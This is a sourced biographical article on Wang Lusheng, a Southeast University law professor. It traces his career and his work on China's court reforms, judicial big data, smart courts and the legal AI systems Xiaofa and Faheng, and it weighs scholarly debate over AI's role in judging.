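# Wang Lusheng (王禄生): Career and Research on Judicial Reform, Judicial Big Data and Smart Courts

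## Education, appointments and the court reforms behind the career

Wang Lusheng (王禄生) is a professor of law at Southeast University in Nanjing. He studies the reform of the Chinese courts since 2014, artificial intelligence for the courts, and the growth of judicial big data. Judicial big data refers to both the large volume of judgments, case files and court-management records that courts now hold in digital form and the computer analysis of those records.

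In late 2024 Wang also directed the university's Social Science Department and was president of the Digital Law Research Society, a branch of the Jiangsu Law Society. Digital law (数字法学) is the Chinese academic field that studies the law of data and algorithms and the use of computing in legal work. He appeared under both titles at a meeting on 24 November 2024, according to Southeast University Law School's *The 2024 Annual Conference of the Digital Law Research Association of Jiangsu* (2025). Whether he still holds the two posts in 2026 is unconfirmed. The law school's dean is Zhanglin Xiong, not Wang, according to the school's *Dean’s Message*.

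### The reforms of 2014 and the smart courts

Chinese judges used to work in a hierarchy much like that of a government office. A court might give the title of judge to people who ran its personnel department or rarely heard a case, and a judge who did hear cases often needed a division head or the court president to approve the judgment. Reforms that began in pilot courts in 2014 sought to change both practices. The judge quota system (员额制) caps the number of judges in each court, with a national ceiling of 39 percent of established posts, and separates judges from assistants and administrative staff. Sitting judges had to compete for fewer places. By mid-2017 the courts had selected about 120,000 judges from some 210,000 people who had held the title. Under a related reform, the selected judges had to decide their own cases and answer for the results.

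The Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, also directs court reform nationwide. Assessing its own work in a white paper on these years, *中国法院的司法改革（2013—2018）* (2019), the court credits the programme with gains in efficiency, competence and public credibility. The white paper also restates the constitutional rule that courts decide cases free from interference by administrative organs, social organisations and individuals, a list that does not include the Communist Party. Lu Wei, a criminal lawyer in Shanghai, told the news site Sixth Tone in 2016 that, because of political pressure, some verdicts did not reflect the judge's own application of the law.

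The quota system cut the number of people allowed to decide cases just as the number of cases was rising, partly because from May 2015 courts had to register any suit that met the formal requirements. In an interview for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, Zhuhao Wang, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, put the limited number of judges first among the biggest challenges for Chinese courts and traced it to personnel reform. Lu Wei thought that low pay, together with pressure to deliver verdicts, was also driving judges out of the profession. Sixth Tone's *Server of Justice* (2016) cites a survey of 2,660 judges, published in November 2015, in which the average salary was 50,676 yuan a year, then about $7,745.

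Over the same years the courts began to publish their judgments. The Supreme People's Court created the website China Judgments Online on 1 July 2013 and ordered courts at every level to post their judgments there, except in special circumstances. By December 2020 the site held more than 100 million documents, according to Nanjing University's *How to Conduct Social Science Research on Legal Judgments?* (2021), the notice of a seminar on using such texts as research data. (Some accounts, including Sixth Tone's, date the database to January 2014, when the nationwide duty to publish took effect.) This was a major change for scholars of the courts, because many earlier studies had depended on whatever files a cooperative local court would open.

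Access has since become harder. Pekingnology's *Tsinghua law professors call for renewing open access to China's court judgments* reports an online discussion in which the Tsinghua law professor He Haibo described the challenges facing what the newsletter calls the world's largest and most ambitious judicial transparency initiative. Researchers who rely on the public site therefore work with a sample that the courts choose and that has changed over time.

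The court system also holds a second, internal store of data. According to a report on court computerisation, *中国法院信息化发展报告(No.1·2017)(英文版)* (2017), the Supreme People's Court began organising a central platform in 2013 to gather cases from courts across the country, and the platform went online on 1 July 2014. The first stage was to connect every court in China. Published judgments give the outcome and the court's stated reasons, but hearing transcripts, the parties' written arguments and the research judges do before a ruling mostly remain within the courts. Researchers in Wang's field who want to know how a court reached its decision therefore need that court's cooperation.

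The smart court (智慧法院) programme, the official plan to run filing, hearings, judging support and court management on digital systems, builds on this data. Parties can file suits and attend hearings online. Software can find similar earlier cases, draft routine parts of a document, or warn a judge that a planned sentence is out of line with those cases. Past rulings do not bind later courts in China the way they do in England or the United States, but judges can use them as a reference, and court leaders want similar cases to have similar outcomes.

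The technology clearly appeals to overworked courts, but it raises worries about who ends up in control. Jiajun Luo, a public law scholar at New York University, argues that technology now strengthens both legalism and state control, often at the expense of judges' autonomy. His argument appears in the University of Cologne's blog series *Smart Courts and Smart Governance in China*, which grew out of a workshop in July 2025. An older worry is about the machine itself. *China's Grand Design of People's Smart Courts* (Zheng, 2020) retells a science-fiction contest in which a computer called Cyber IX gives up against a human prodigy, who then tells the court that his computing powers have cost him his humanity. The quota reform gives both worries more weight because it was meant to ensure that the judge who hears a case also decides it. A system that flags unusual judgments to that judge's superiors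 could bring back some of the supervision the reform was intended to remove.

### From associate professor to deputy dean

Wang's degrees, doctoral university, thesis subject and supervisor are all unconfirmed. The closest thing to a clue is an acknowledgement in *Judicial Big Data and Big-Data-Based Legal Research in China*, where Zuo Weimin and Wang Chanyuan (2020) thank "Dr Wang Lusheng", among others, for comments on the article. Both worked at Sichuan University, which makes it a plausible guess for his doctorate. But scholars often thank colleagues at other universities, and Wang Lusheng was an obvious reader for an article on judicial big data wherever he had trained. The acknowledgement does show that two people in his field knew him and used the title "Dr".

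The date of his arrival at Southeast University is also unconfirmed. He was there by March 2016, when Sixth Tone described him as an associate professor specialising in legal data research. Southeast University Law School's *About* traces the school's roots to 1927, but the national reorganisation of universities in 1952 moved its law discipline to Shanghai, and the campus taught no law until the university set up a new law department in 1995. The department became a full law school in September 2006 and gained general authority to award doctorates in law only in 2016. As a young school in a university better known for engineering, it had good reason to back a subject that needed both lawyers and programmers.

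Wang's sceptical remarks to Sixth Tone are an early record of his views. The article was mainly about Jiang Yong, a Beijing lawyer who had built a private database of more than 22 million rulings when the official one held about 16 million. It also covered a November 2015 agreement between the e-commerce company Alibaba and the High People's Court of Zhejiang province to use Alibaba's data to support court proceedings. The plan stalled when Alibaba proposed using transaction records from Alipay, its mobile payment service, to check defendants' claims that they could not afford to pay damages. Wang said that nobody had authorised the partners to use such private data. Everyone was talking about big data, he said, but "what they can do is actually very little", because existing law did not make enough data available.

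Eleven months later, on 16 February 2017, Wang and the law school's dean, Liu Yanhong, visited the Supreme People's Court Information Center, which held the data. They discussed cooperation on smart courts, including the work of the research base that the court had set up at Southeast University. Wang, still an associate professor, gave a presentation that reviewed the state of the judicial data research team, according to Southeast University Law School's *Prof. Liu Yanhong and Associate Prof. Wang Lusheng were invited to participate* (2017). The visit meant that he had a way to ask for the data he had found missing a year earlier, though it does not prove that the court then gave the team access to its files. It also meant that his research now depended to some degree on the institution it examined.

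His next promotion came between that visit and the spring of 2019, though the school's English notices leave his new rank unclear. In April 2019 Southeast University Law School (2019) called him "Professor Wang Lusheng" when he chaired a visitor's lecture on AI law, the first held at the judicial big data base. In May, *Researcher Wang Lusheng from Law School of Southeast University was Invited* (Southeast University Law School, 2019) used "researcher" instead. The change in title was almost certainly not a demotion, because Chinese universities have a research ladder beside the teaching ladder, and its top rank, *yanjiuyuan* (研究员), usually translated as "researcher", is equal to a full professorship. Wang probably held the research title in 2019, and "professor" in April was either a courtesy or a loose translation.

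The May notice concerned a forum on smart justice at Tsinghua University, where Wang was one of seven keynote speakers. He spoke about robots that answer legal questions and described the faults of existing ones in China and abroad. He proposed work on a better base of legal knowledge, the ability to keep up a conversation over several rounds of questions, and dialogue that responds to the user's emotions. He had moved from explaining in 2016 why big data could do so little in law to listing what engineers should fix.

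By July 2019 he was also one of the law school's deputy deans. Southeast University Law School's *Researcher Wang Lusheng of Our Institute Went to Ali Cloud Computing* (2019) describes a meeting on 25 October at Alibaba's cloud computing company in Hangzhou, part of a national project on litigation services. Its headline names Wang Lusheng, but its text has "Wang Chensheng, deputy dean", very probably a translation error. Another notice from the same week, Southeast University Law School's *Researcher Wang Lusheng of our Institute was Invited to Zhejiang Police College* (2019), confirms his post. It lists "Researcher Wang Lusheng, deputy dean" as a guest at a policing forum in Hangzhou on 26 October, where he chaired the opening keynote session.

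The July date comes from a meeting of law school deans and deputy deans from the Yangtze River Delta, the region around Shanghai. Southeast University Law School's *Researcher Wang Lusheng form the Law School Attended the Dean's Forum* (2019) lists him as "Vice President" of the law school, another common translation of 副院长 (deputy dean). A Chinese law school usually has several deputy deans, who divide matters such as teaching, research and student affairs under the dean. Wang's responsibilities are unconfirmed, but he gave a keynote at the forum in the session on developing faculty and academic disciplines. The dates he took up and left the post are also unconfirmed.

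### University and learned-society offices in 2024

In its 2024 notices, Southeast University Law School consistently calls Wang "professor". It uses the title loosely in *Professor Wang Lusheng and His team from Southeast University's Digital Law Team* (2024), about a July visit to the Shanghai Law Society, giving it to two colleagues who appear without it in a similar October notice. But its usage for Wang is consistent enough to trust. The title may reflect a formal move from the research track to the teaching track, or only a change of translator.

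Wang also held a university-wide post. On 21 September 2024, he led a visit to Southwest University of Political Science and Law as director of Southeast University's Social Sciences Department, according to Southeast University Law School's *Prof. Wang Lusheng and His Team From Digital Law Team* (2024). At Chinese universities, such a department manages research in the humanities and social sciences, including grant applications, prizes and research institutes, and does not normally teach. The university's rules on these institutes, *东南大学人文社科科研机构管理办法* (2018), divide them into those for basic research, which should produce original theory, papers and books and train postgraduates, and those for applied research. The talks during the visit included laboratories for the humanities, ways to turn research into usable products, and cooperation with companies, all of which Wang could discuss from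 experience.

Wang is also president of the Digital Law Research Society, a specialist branch of one of China's law societies, which are official bodies under Party leadership that bring together academics, judges, prosecutors and civil servants. The branch's annual meeting in Nantong gives a fair picture of what he oversees. The society received 545 papers for the meeting, and anonymous reviewers chose 70 for prizes. With the newspaper *Legal Daily*, it also gave awards to twenty digital projects in the province. Wang chaired the opening ceremony and joined the heads of two Nantong courts in unveiling a plaque for a digital law workstation. Jiang Wei, a vice president of the China Law Society and a guest speaker, called the workstation a new step towards putting research to practical use. Southeast University's legal large language model, a text-generating AI model trained on legal material,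 was also released at the meeting.

The post also has a political side. At the meeting, Zhou Jiye, president of the Jiangsu Law Society, gave the branch three instructions. The first was to keep a firm political direction and guard its ideological position, and the last was to improve organisation and training. These instructions are part of the setting in which Wang holds the post and are relevant context for his work on court reform, but they are not evidence of his own views.

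Digital law covers far more than courts. At Nantong, one speaker asked what rights the holder of a data set has. A prosecutor from the city of Kunshan described software that searches records for venues that illegally admit minors, and a judge's assistant discussed who is liable when generative AI infringes someone's rights. Song and Zhao (2024) divide the field's short history into three stages in their survey, *中国数字法学研究的奠基与深拓（2018-2023）*. The field began with intelligent justice and smart courts, then spread to privacy, platforms, algorithms and online crime while China was drafting its Civil Code and personal information law. Wang's talks and projects up to 2019 belong to the first stage, so he was working on the field's founding subject before most of his colleagues joined it.

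Sun (2026), in *法學學術期刊如何回應數字法學*, counts digital law among the fastest-growing branches of Chinese legal scholarship and reports two common complaints, that it is anti-intellectual and that it deals with imaginary problems. Song and Zhao report a related charge, that the field produces "academic bubbles" because it neglects the basic theory and categories of law. They add that its researchers have yet to merge the vocabularies of the disciplines they borrow from. The charge of imaginary problems is hard to press against Wang, who studies how courts use software they have already installed. The complaint about neglected theory is a fairer test of his work, and readers can judge it only from his books and articles.

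## Publications on judicial reform and on AI in courts

Two of Wang's articles on AI in the courts are on record, one from 2019 on risks and ethics and one from 2021 on the smart court programme. Both are theoretical, and their detailed arguments are unconfirmed. The strongest evidence that he has done empirical work is that he helped with another scholar's study of local courts. The titles of any empirical studies he wrote himself are unconfirmed. Other scholars' work on the same problems helps explain why his subject matters, but it is not evidence of his own views.

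### Fieldwork on how courts choose judges

Wang assisted with Zuo Weimin's *省级统管地方法院法官任用改革审思* (2015), a study of the appointment of judges in local courts. Zuo, a professor at Sichuan University, thanks Wang and seven others for their help. This is a second link between Wang and Sichuan, five years earlier than the 2020 acknowledgement. The design and conclusions are Zuo's, but Wang's assistance shows that he had contact with field research on court personnel while the 2014 reforms were getting under way.

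One of those reforms was to move control of local courts' staff, money and property up to the province. To understand what this would change, Zuo first studied who actually decided which people became judges or were promoted to leading posts in basic-level and intermediate courts, the two lowest of China's four levels. Local people's congresses formally appoint judges, but Zuo found that in most cases the court itself and the Party leadership group at the same level made the decision. Outside bodies and higher courts took part only in choosing court leaders. Candidates faced some competition, and professional ability counted most, though management ability also carried some weight.

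Zuo thought this system was cheap and fairly good at finding competent people, but had obvious problems. Provincial control might weaken local favouritism and factions, but provincial officials would know less about the candidates, and appointments would cost more. He therefore recommended limited centralisation, with authority delegated to different levels.

A researcher could not have learned this from statutes or judgments, since neither records who settled an appointment before the formal vote. But dependence on access weakens such work. Zuo thanks the leaders and judges of the courts he investigated, and courts that welcome researchers may differ from others. The findings also predate the nationwide spread of the quota system, so they describe how the older generation of judges got their posts, not how quota selection worked.

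### The flaws of published judgments as data

The online database of judgments looked promising because fieldwork reaches only a few courts. Zuo (2018), in *迈向大数据法律研究*, explains that a data set covering every case in a field avoids sampling errors, and that analysis is also much faster. But Zuo warns that many legal scholars mistake any large or neatly structured collection for big data. A million judgments are still a sample if the courts decided two million cases, and even a very large sample can be badly skewed.

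Zuo returned to the problem two years later with Wang Chanyuan, in the article that Wang Lusheng commented on. They find that research using the new databases lacks academic depth and relies on immature techniques. They attribute this to flawed data, the technical skill the work demands, and too little theoretical ambition among researchers. They recommend using more statistics and computer science while continuing small-scale studies and tying the data to theory.

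In *法学研究中裁判文书运用的方法论检讨*, He Ting (2022), a professor at Beijing Normal University, tested the complaint on criminal law by analysing the content of articles in leading journals that used published judgments. He found irregular practice at every stage, from how authors obtained and sampled the judgments to how far they extended their conclusions. Authors also paid little attention to the basic peculiarities of judgments as a source, such as the unclear total number of judgments and the possibility that the published ones may not represent the rest.

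Suppose a scholar finds that one city's published theft judgments contain few long prison terms. The city's judges may be lenient, or the court may have posted fewer of its serious cases. The scholar cannot tell which from the database alone, even by collecting more judgments from it, and needs the court's own caseload figures or a visit to the court. He Ting still expects published judgments to remain a main source for a long time, because other legal data in China are very hard to get.

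The same gaps also affect legal software. In a newspaper commentary, *人工智能司法应用须守住人本底线*, Chen Bing and Xu Qidi (2026) of Nankai University point out that a model's output can reflect both unrepresentative training data and the bias of past judgments. They see the People's Court Case Library, which opened to the public in February 2024, as a partial remedy that gives legal software an authoritative source. The library should help judges who need a reliable precedent, but it does little for researchers studying what courts usually do, because its selected cases are even less representative than those in the general database.

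### Wang's articles of 2019 and 2021

Wang's 2019 article, *司法大数据与人工智能技术应用的风险及伦理规制*, covers the risks of using judicial big data and AI and the ethical regulation of their use. It appeared in that year's second issue of the law journal *法商研究* (Studies in Law and Business). The topic was already common. The bibliography of Papagianneas's Leiden doctoral thesis, *Smart courts, smart justice* (2024), lists two articles from 2018, one by Cheng Fanqing on the problems of judicial AI in China and one by Feng Jiao and Hu Ming on the promise and limits of smart justice.

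Wang's 2021 article, *智慧法院建设的中国经验及其路径优化*, appeared in *内蒙古社会科学* (Inner Mongolia Social Sciences). The title refers to China's experience in building smart courts and ways to improve on it, so Wang probably assumed that the programme would continue. Song and Zhao cite the article as an example of research on whether smart courts are timely and necessary, and on the strengths and weaknesses of online justice. They treat the possibility of AI deciding cases as a separate line of research, and report that scholars see it as the central question about AI in the judicial process.

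Song and Zhao also complain that research on smart courts mostly summarizes problems that have already arisen in practice and rarely anticipates new ones. That criticism could apply to an article about improving an existing programme, but researchers cannot study how judges use a system until the judges have it.

Liu Yanhong, the dean who went with Wang to the Supreme People's Court in 2017 and knew his work well, published a harsher criticism in 2019, attacking what she called the anti-intellectual turn in legal research on AI. As Song and Zhao summarise it, Liu argues that AI has not challenged the basic theory or doctrines of law, and that the only real difficulty is how to apply existing knowledge to new settings. This seems right about many of the questions in Wang's field. Who is responsible for a wrong judgment, for example, is an old question that software makes harder to answer but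 doesn't change. But that still leaves a lot of work to do, and by 2022 Liu was herself writing about AI in smart courts.

### From weak use to 600,000 cases

Wang told Sixth Tone in 2016 that big data could do very little in law because too little data was available. Zuo (2019), in *热与冷* ("Hot and Cold"), reached a similar view of legal AI as a whole. He found that China's government and scholars gave it more attention than those of many other countries, yet it had little effect in the courts. In the United States, where legal AI had far less government support, some local projects had done well. Zuo attributed the difference to China's weaker preparation, different research methods, insufficient legal data and the limits of the technology. He wanted law schools to hire statisticians and computer scientists and to teach legal AI as a subject.

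The claim that courts hardly use AI is now out of date. Shenzhen's courts launched an AI system to assist with trials on 28 June 2024, and two years later it had assisted in more than 600,000 cases, according to *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障* (2026), a report by the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经). A district court in Zhuhai launched its own platform in September 2024, using a model it had trained itself. Chen and Xu write that software now does much of the work of sorting materials, identifying disputed issues and drafting in simple cases.

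The Supreme People's Court (2022) told courts in *关于规范和加强人工智能司法应用的意见* to have a fairly complete set of AI applications by 2025 and to noticeably reduce judges' routine work. It also called for AI to support every stage of a case by 2030.

The Shenzhen figure addresses only part of Zuo's criticism, because he was writing about results. A system can "take part" in a case whether it reads a scanned form or drafts the whole judgment. A better test would compare the time judges spent, the errors they made and how often higher courts overturned their rulings in similar cases with and without the system.

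### Where the software should stop

The software's limits matter more as courts use it more heavily. Ma Changshan (2020) argues in *司法人工智能的重塑效应及其限度* that algorithms can promote formal justice (applying the same rule in the same way to everyone) but in difficult cases can hardly achieve substantive justice (reaching the right result for the people involved).

If two tenants each owe three months' rent, a program given only the debt and the contract will treat them alike, and that may be enough for formal justice. But a fair judge would want to know if one landlord had left the heating broken all winter. The program can take account of the heating only if its designers anticipated such a fact and someone recorded it. Better models can process more of the file than the systems of 2020 could, so they will miss fewer such facts, but they cannot settle how much the heating should count when the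 law leaves that to the judge. Ma accepts that AI has made the courts more effective, and wants rules for algorithmic decisions and a way for people to challenge those decisions.

Under the 2022 opinion, AI only assists judges, who may use its output for reference but make the decision and bear the responsibility themselves. The court repeated this in its March 2026 work report. Chen and Xu doubt that describing AI as an assistant is enough. A judge who sees a suggested sentencing range may check the case less carefully because the figure looks scientific, a tendency known as automation bias. Even seemingly clerical tasks, such as sorting similar cases or summarising evidence, affect what the judge reads first.

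The commentary would therefore draw the line by the effect of an output, whatever task produced it. AI may search, summarise, warn and propose options, but it may not be the sole or decisive basis for a ruling. Anything that materially affects a party's rights needs a human review in which the judge can understand the grounds and reject them, and the parties must also be able to object. This is a more useful rule than "AI only assists", but a judge who must check every summary against the file saves much less time, and saving time was the reason for buying the software. The commentary gives no figures on how often judges overrule their systems, which would show whether judges really review the output.

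Zheng Xi's 2025 article *科技企业参与人工智能司法应用及其规制*, published in the same journal as Wang's 2019 article, identifies a further risk from outside the courts. Technology companies officially develop, maintain and run the systems, but Zheng argues that in effect they also process case data, control parts of the procedure and take part in judging. He would restrict them to "limited participation", with technical standards, data-protection duties and supervision of their role. The argument is relevant to Wang's own position because he has worked with companies as well as courts.

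### The French ban on profiling judges

In 2019 France banned the use of court data to profile judges. Companies had begun to offer such profiles, which *Profiling of judges* (Shefet, 2020) describes as meant to identify a judge's personal preferences and perhaps bias. A lawyer might learn from a profile, for example, that one judge awards higher damages than a colleague.

Article 33 of France's justice reform law forbids anyone to reuse data that identify judges or court clerks for "evaluating, analyzing or predicting their actual or supposed professional practices", as translated in the ABA Journal's *France bans publishing of judicial analytics and prompts criminal penalty*. The penalty is up to five years in prison. The ban covers reuse with that purpose or that result, so an academic could break the law by publishing a table that rated judges, even unintentionally. It applies to the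 judge's identity, so it still allows figures on a whole court. But if one judge in a small court hears all the cases of a certain type, the court's figures for those cases also describe that judge's work.

The same reform made court decisions available to the public online for free. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald, in its note *France Bans Analytics of Judges' Decisions*, the ban aims to limit forum-shopping, in which litigants pick the court where they expect the friendliest judge. Ghosh (2019), in *French Law Criminalizing Data Analytics of Judicial Decision Making*, writes that the ban was also justified by the privacy of judges, but thinks more is at stake than privacy and reputation.

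The privacy argument is the weaker of the two, because a judgment is a public act by a public official. Forum-shopping is a real harm, and it favours whoever can pay for the data. But experienced lawyers already know the habits of the judges they appear before, and the ban preserves that advantage by denying newcomers the figures. It also removes one of the few ways for outsiders to discover that a judge treats some groups more harshly. The best argument for the ban may be that the figures are easy to misread. A judge who hears mostly weak asylum claims will reject more of them than a colleague with stronger cases, and a ranking of judges will make that look like prejudice. Requiring anyone who publishes the figures to disclose their method and adjust for the mix of cases would deal with that problem less harshly than a prison sentence.

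What Wang concludes from the French ban is unconfirmed. In China, the court system itself holds the most complete data on individual judges, and its software can already compare a planned sentence with earlier ones. If China applied the French rule only to companies and scholars, court leaders would keep their profiles of judges, while the public would lose the means to make its own. A profile held by the court president is the more serious threat to a judge whom the quota reform was supposed to free from superiors' control. A rule suited to China would have to specify who inside a court may see such comparisons and whether they may affect a judge's appraisal or promotion.

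### Language models since 2023

No article by Wang from 2025 or 2026 is confirmed, so his current view of language models has to be inferred from what he builds and promotes. In March 2025 his team released Faheng-R1, a legal large language model. *Southeast University launches China's first deep reasoning legal AI model 'Faheng-R1'* (2025) presents it as a step from simple question-answering to a collaborative partner for legal professionals. Wang later told visiting scholars about an upgraded version meant to work better in judicial settings, according to Southeast University Law School's *Artificial Intelligence Assisted Legislation Seminar Successfully Held*.

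This seems consistent with his 2019 talk at Tsinghua, in which he treated the faults of legal AI as engineering problems. He has since led a team that tries to solve them. A fault particular to the newer models is that they can invent statutes and cases in fluent prose. Chen and Xu describe how a court fined two New York lawyers and their firm in 2023 for citing precedents that ChatGPT had made up. They also report that a Chinese model, Faguan, has passed the national legal qualification examination in tests, but add that a good mark does not prove a model can establish facts or weigh competing interests. It is unconfirmed whether Wang would let a model propose the outcome of a disputed case.

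## Technical projects, partners and the digital law team

Wang has done most of his technical work as the head of a group. In September 2019 he was director of the Supreme People's Court's Judicial Big Data Research Base at Southeast University, and by 2024 he led the law school's digital law team. The school's notices about this work often put the leader's name first, so his own contribution to each system takes some effort to determine.

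### The research base and a robot called Xiaofa

The base existed by February 2017, when Wang visited the court, but its founding date and the date he became director are unconfirmed. It draws on the university's lawyers, computer scientists and mathematicians, and it both does research and makes software. According to China Justice Observer's *Big Data, AI and China's Justice* (2019), the base had developed products for the Supreme People's Court and local courts, and had won the Shanghai round of that year's Global Legal Hackathon.

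The best-documented product is Xiaofa (小法), a robot that Wang and his team developed to answer legal questions. Wang described it on 21 September 2019 at a seminar on legal big data, the third in a series, that the law school hosted in Nanjing. By then, Xiaofa had handled 15.4 million consultations and its knowledge base held 500,000 entries.

He sorted such robots into four generations. In the first, people build the knowledge base by hand and the robot matches keywords. The second covers particular fields of law and has a partly automated knowledge base, but it handles each question separately. The third can follow a conversation over several questions, and the fourth would expand its own knowledge and respond with emotion. Wang placed Xiaofa between the second and the third.

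The legal robot Xiaofa's 15.4 million consultations show that people wanted free legal answers, but the total includes wrong answers, and Xiaofa's error rate is unconfirmed. A robot that cannot ask follow-up questions has to guess at missing facts. For example, someone who asks how long they have to sue over unpaid wages may not mention when they left the job.

Speakers from the court and from technology companies also addressed the seminar. Li Jianli, assistant director of the court's Information Center, described a national system that collects information on every court, judge and case in real time. Courts can use it to assess individual judges' performance, so by 2019 China already had an official system for the kind of internal profiling that France's ban would not cover. Wu Pingping of the internet company Tencent had analysed 20,300 judgments that mentioned electronic evidence and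 found that courts admitted it in only 7.2 percent of the cases. As a remedy, Wu proposed blockchain, a tamper-resistant form of record-keeping that Tencent was developing for court use.

### A national project with thirteen partners

Professor Zhou Youyong, not Wang, led the law school's largest project on record, a three-year study of technology to help people through every stage of a lawsuit. The state approved it in 2018 under the National Key R&D Program. The budget was 71.24 million yuan (a little over $10 million), of which the central government provided 23.24 million. The source of the other 48 million is unconfirmed, though the partners probably supplied much of it.

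According to Southeast University Law School, the project had thirteen partners, including Alibaba Cloud, the software companies Beijing Huayu and Beiming Software, and a national institute for electronics standards. The Judicial Big Data Research Base and a Ministry of Education laboratory for computer networks at the university supported the work. Wang was therefore connected to the project through the base, and he very probably attended at least one working meeting. Whether he led any part of the project is unconfirmed.

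The project set out to solve six problems:

- getting advice about a lawsuit;
- making decisions about litigation, such as whether to sue;
- preparing the necessary materials;
- delivering legal documents to the people involved;
- preserving property, which usually means freezing a defendant's assets so that there is something left to pay a judgment;
- mediating a dispute online.

These problems mostly affect the parties, and the project aimed to let them deal with a court at any time and from anywhere. Xiaofa meets the same need as the first item on the list, but it is unconfirmed whether the project funded it. The project's results and final evaluation are also unconfirmed.

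### From the facts of a case to a draft settlement

Wang's involvement is clearest in the sixth part, online mediation. He and a doctoral student, Chen Chenxin, attended the October 2019 meeting at Alibaba Cloud in Hangzhou with two senior Alibaba algorithm specialists, Sun Changlong and Zhou Xin, and Chen Minyang, a product specialist from Gongdao Technology. They discussed the tasks due under the project plan and a mediation platform for an internet court, which hears online disputes over the internet.

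According to Southeast University Law School, the system was to generate a mediation plan from the circumstances of a case, and then draft the documents. For example, if a shopper wanted 3,000 yuan back for a camera that arrived damaged and the seller blamed the courier, the software might use the order, the photographs and both sides' accounts to propose that the seller refund 2,000 yuan and the shopper keep the camera. If both agreed, it would draft the agreement.

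How the system was to arrive at a figure like 2,000 yuan is unconfirmed. A program could learn from what courts award in similar cases or from what people have settled for. Settlements will often be lower than court awards, because some people accept a poor offer when they cannot wait for a better one. A system that learned from those settlements would suggest similarly low amounts to later shoppers.

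Mediation is still a sensible place to try such software, since either side can refuse the proposal. The risk is that both sides will settle too close to the first number they see, which psychologists call the anchoring effect. Zheng Xi, a professor at Beijing Foreign Studies University, warns of this effect on judges who use AI. It could easily be worse for a shopper who has no lawyer and has never seen a similar case.

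### When a supplier takes part in judging

Alibaba had its own interest in online mediation because buyers and sellers on its shopping sites end up in the kind of disputes being mediated. There is no recorded evidence that it biased the software. But Zheng warns that a company could design an algorithm in its own favour and that outsiders would struggle to detect this.

His examples show that companies already do much more than supply tools. Beijing Huayu, a partner in the 2018 project, had built more than 5,000 technology-equipped courtrooms and was processing over 20,000 hours of hearing recordings a day. In Hefei, a court and the speech-recognition company iFlytek set up a centre to deliver documents electronically, schedule cases and take transcripts, which gave the company some control over procedure.

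Zheng argues that companies begin to take part in judging when their software recommends similar cases or reviews evidence. Some systems alert a court's leaders when a ruling differs sharply from the software's prediction. Judges can still disagree with the software, but may follow it to avoid having to explain themselves. Defendants are in an even weaker position because they cannot examine the algorithm or its data, or question anyone from the company in court.

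Gao Guibin, an iFlytek vice president, had said at the Nanjing seminar that AI would handle the routine 80 percent of a court's work and people would keep the 20 percent that needs expertise and judgment. Zheng's examples make that division look too simple, since scheduling a hearing or choosing which precedents a judge sees first is routine work that can affect a case.

Zheng would let the companies stay, because he thinks courts cannot build these systems alone. Chinese courts took in 45.57 million cases in 2023, 15.6 percent more than the year before. Under his "limited participation", companies would stay out of the most important decisions, such as whether a defendant is guilty or an official act is lawful. They could not handle the state's most sensitive data, and would have to seal or delete other data when the law and the court required it. Courts would avoid exclusive contracts and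 could drop a supplier whose product was poor.

In one of his more practical proposals, a judge with a software problem would go through the court's own technical office rather than deal directly with the company's engineers. This is inexpensive and removes an obvious opportunity for influence. His proposal on secret algorithms is weaker. He would let companies disclose them under confidentiality agreements to the court and the people affected, and only where the effect on justice or basic rights is serious. That might help a defendant who has a good expert, but later defendants would have to start again.

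The published design of the 2018 project meets only some of Zheng's concerns. It focuses on services for litigants rather than verdicts, and including a standards institute among the partners fits his call for technical standards. But he counts document delivery among the tasks that involve control over procedure, and a mediation plan can settle a dispute just as a judgment can. It is unconfirmed who held the project's data, who could inspect the algorithms and what happened to the data afterwards. However, the project began seven years before his article and three years before China's Data Security Law, on which he bases many of the duties.

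Zheng also cites Wang as one of the scholars who had noticed part of the problem, referring to a 2018 article on the clash between technical and judicial ways of talking about court AI. That article predates the two already described.

### Faheng, the legal language model

The team's best-known recent product is a legal large language model released in Nantong on 24 November 2024. The English notice calls it "Law Balance", while later ones use "Faheng", so the Chinese name is very probably 法衡. Southeast University Law School says the name comes from the *Book of Lord Shang*, an ancient Chinese work on government, which describes law as the weights and measures of the state.

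The team built a corpus from selected court cases, legal texts and other legal material. It used supervised training, in which a model learns from examples of good answers. It also used reinforcement learning from expert feedback, in which experts assess the model's answers and further training makes the kind of answer they prefer more likely.

The model also works through a problem in written steps, with a method for checking each one. In a dismissal case, it might first ask whether the worker was legally an employee, then whether the employer had lawful grounds, and only then what compensation is due. A mistake in the first step can make the final answer wrong even if the arithmetic is correct.

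Finally, the model searches a collection of legal sources and uses the results to write its answer. This reduces the risk of invented statutes and gives the user sources to check, but the model can still find the right article and misread it.

None of this was unusual by late 2024. In a talk summarised by the University of Hong Kong (2025), Wu Yiquan of Zhejiang University described how Zhihai-Luwen, another legal model, similarly combines further training on new text, supervised training and retrieval of sources. The Supreme People's Court introduced its own model, Faxin, in the same month as Faheng (University of Cologne, *AI for China's Courts*, 2026). Any claim that Faheng stands out therefore has to rest on how well it performs. Its original size, test scores and full list of authors are unconfirmed.

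The law school announced that anyone could download the model from open-source platforms in China and abroad, but which platforms it meant is unconfirmed. In April 2025, the SEU (Southeast University) Digital Law Group's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, offered only two models, both from 2023. One, *aijudge*, uses GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and is labeled for predicting judgments and for "court view", the part of a judgment that gives the reasons. The other, *ailawyer*, is a Llama-family model with a blank description. So the group was experimenting with predicting rulings a year and a half before Faheng, though Wang's part in that is unconfirmed.

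Faheng-R1 followed in March 2025, with support from the university's Big Data Computing Center. Its main novelty was what the team calls multi-role data synthesis. The term suggests that the team had a model argue a case from several positions, perhaps as judge, claimant and defendant, and trained Faheng on the results, but the exact procedure is unconfirmed. Students and staff at the law school tested it first. The team also planned to share its reasoning data under an open-source licence, according to *Southeast University launches China's first deep reasoning legal AI model 'Faheng-R1'*.

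In April Wang presented the model to Nangang, a Nanjing steel group that had tried it. He said a company could run Faheng cheaply on its own machines and so keep its contracts and disputes private. He planned to reduce fabricated facts in the model's output and to expand the model to about a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Sun Fei, a Nangang executive, praised the trial, according to Southeast University Law School's *The 'Nangang-Dongda' Legal Artificial Intelligence Seminar was successfully held* (2025). The praise is encouraging, but it came from a guest, and the trial's results are unconfirmed. The expansion would also make it harder to run the model cheaply in-house, because a trillion-parameter model needs far more expensive machines than most companies or local courts own.

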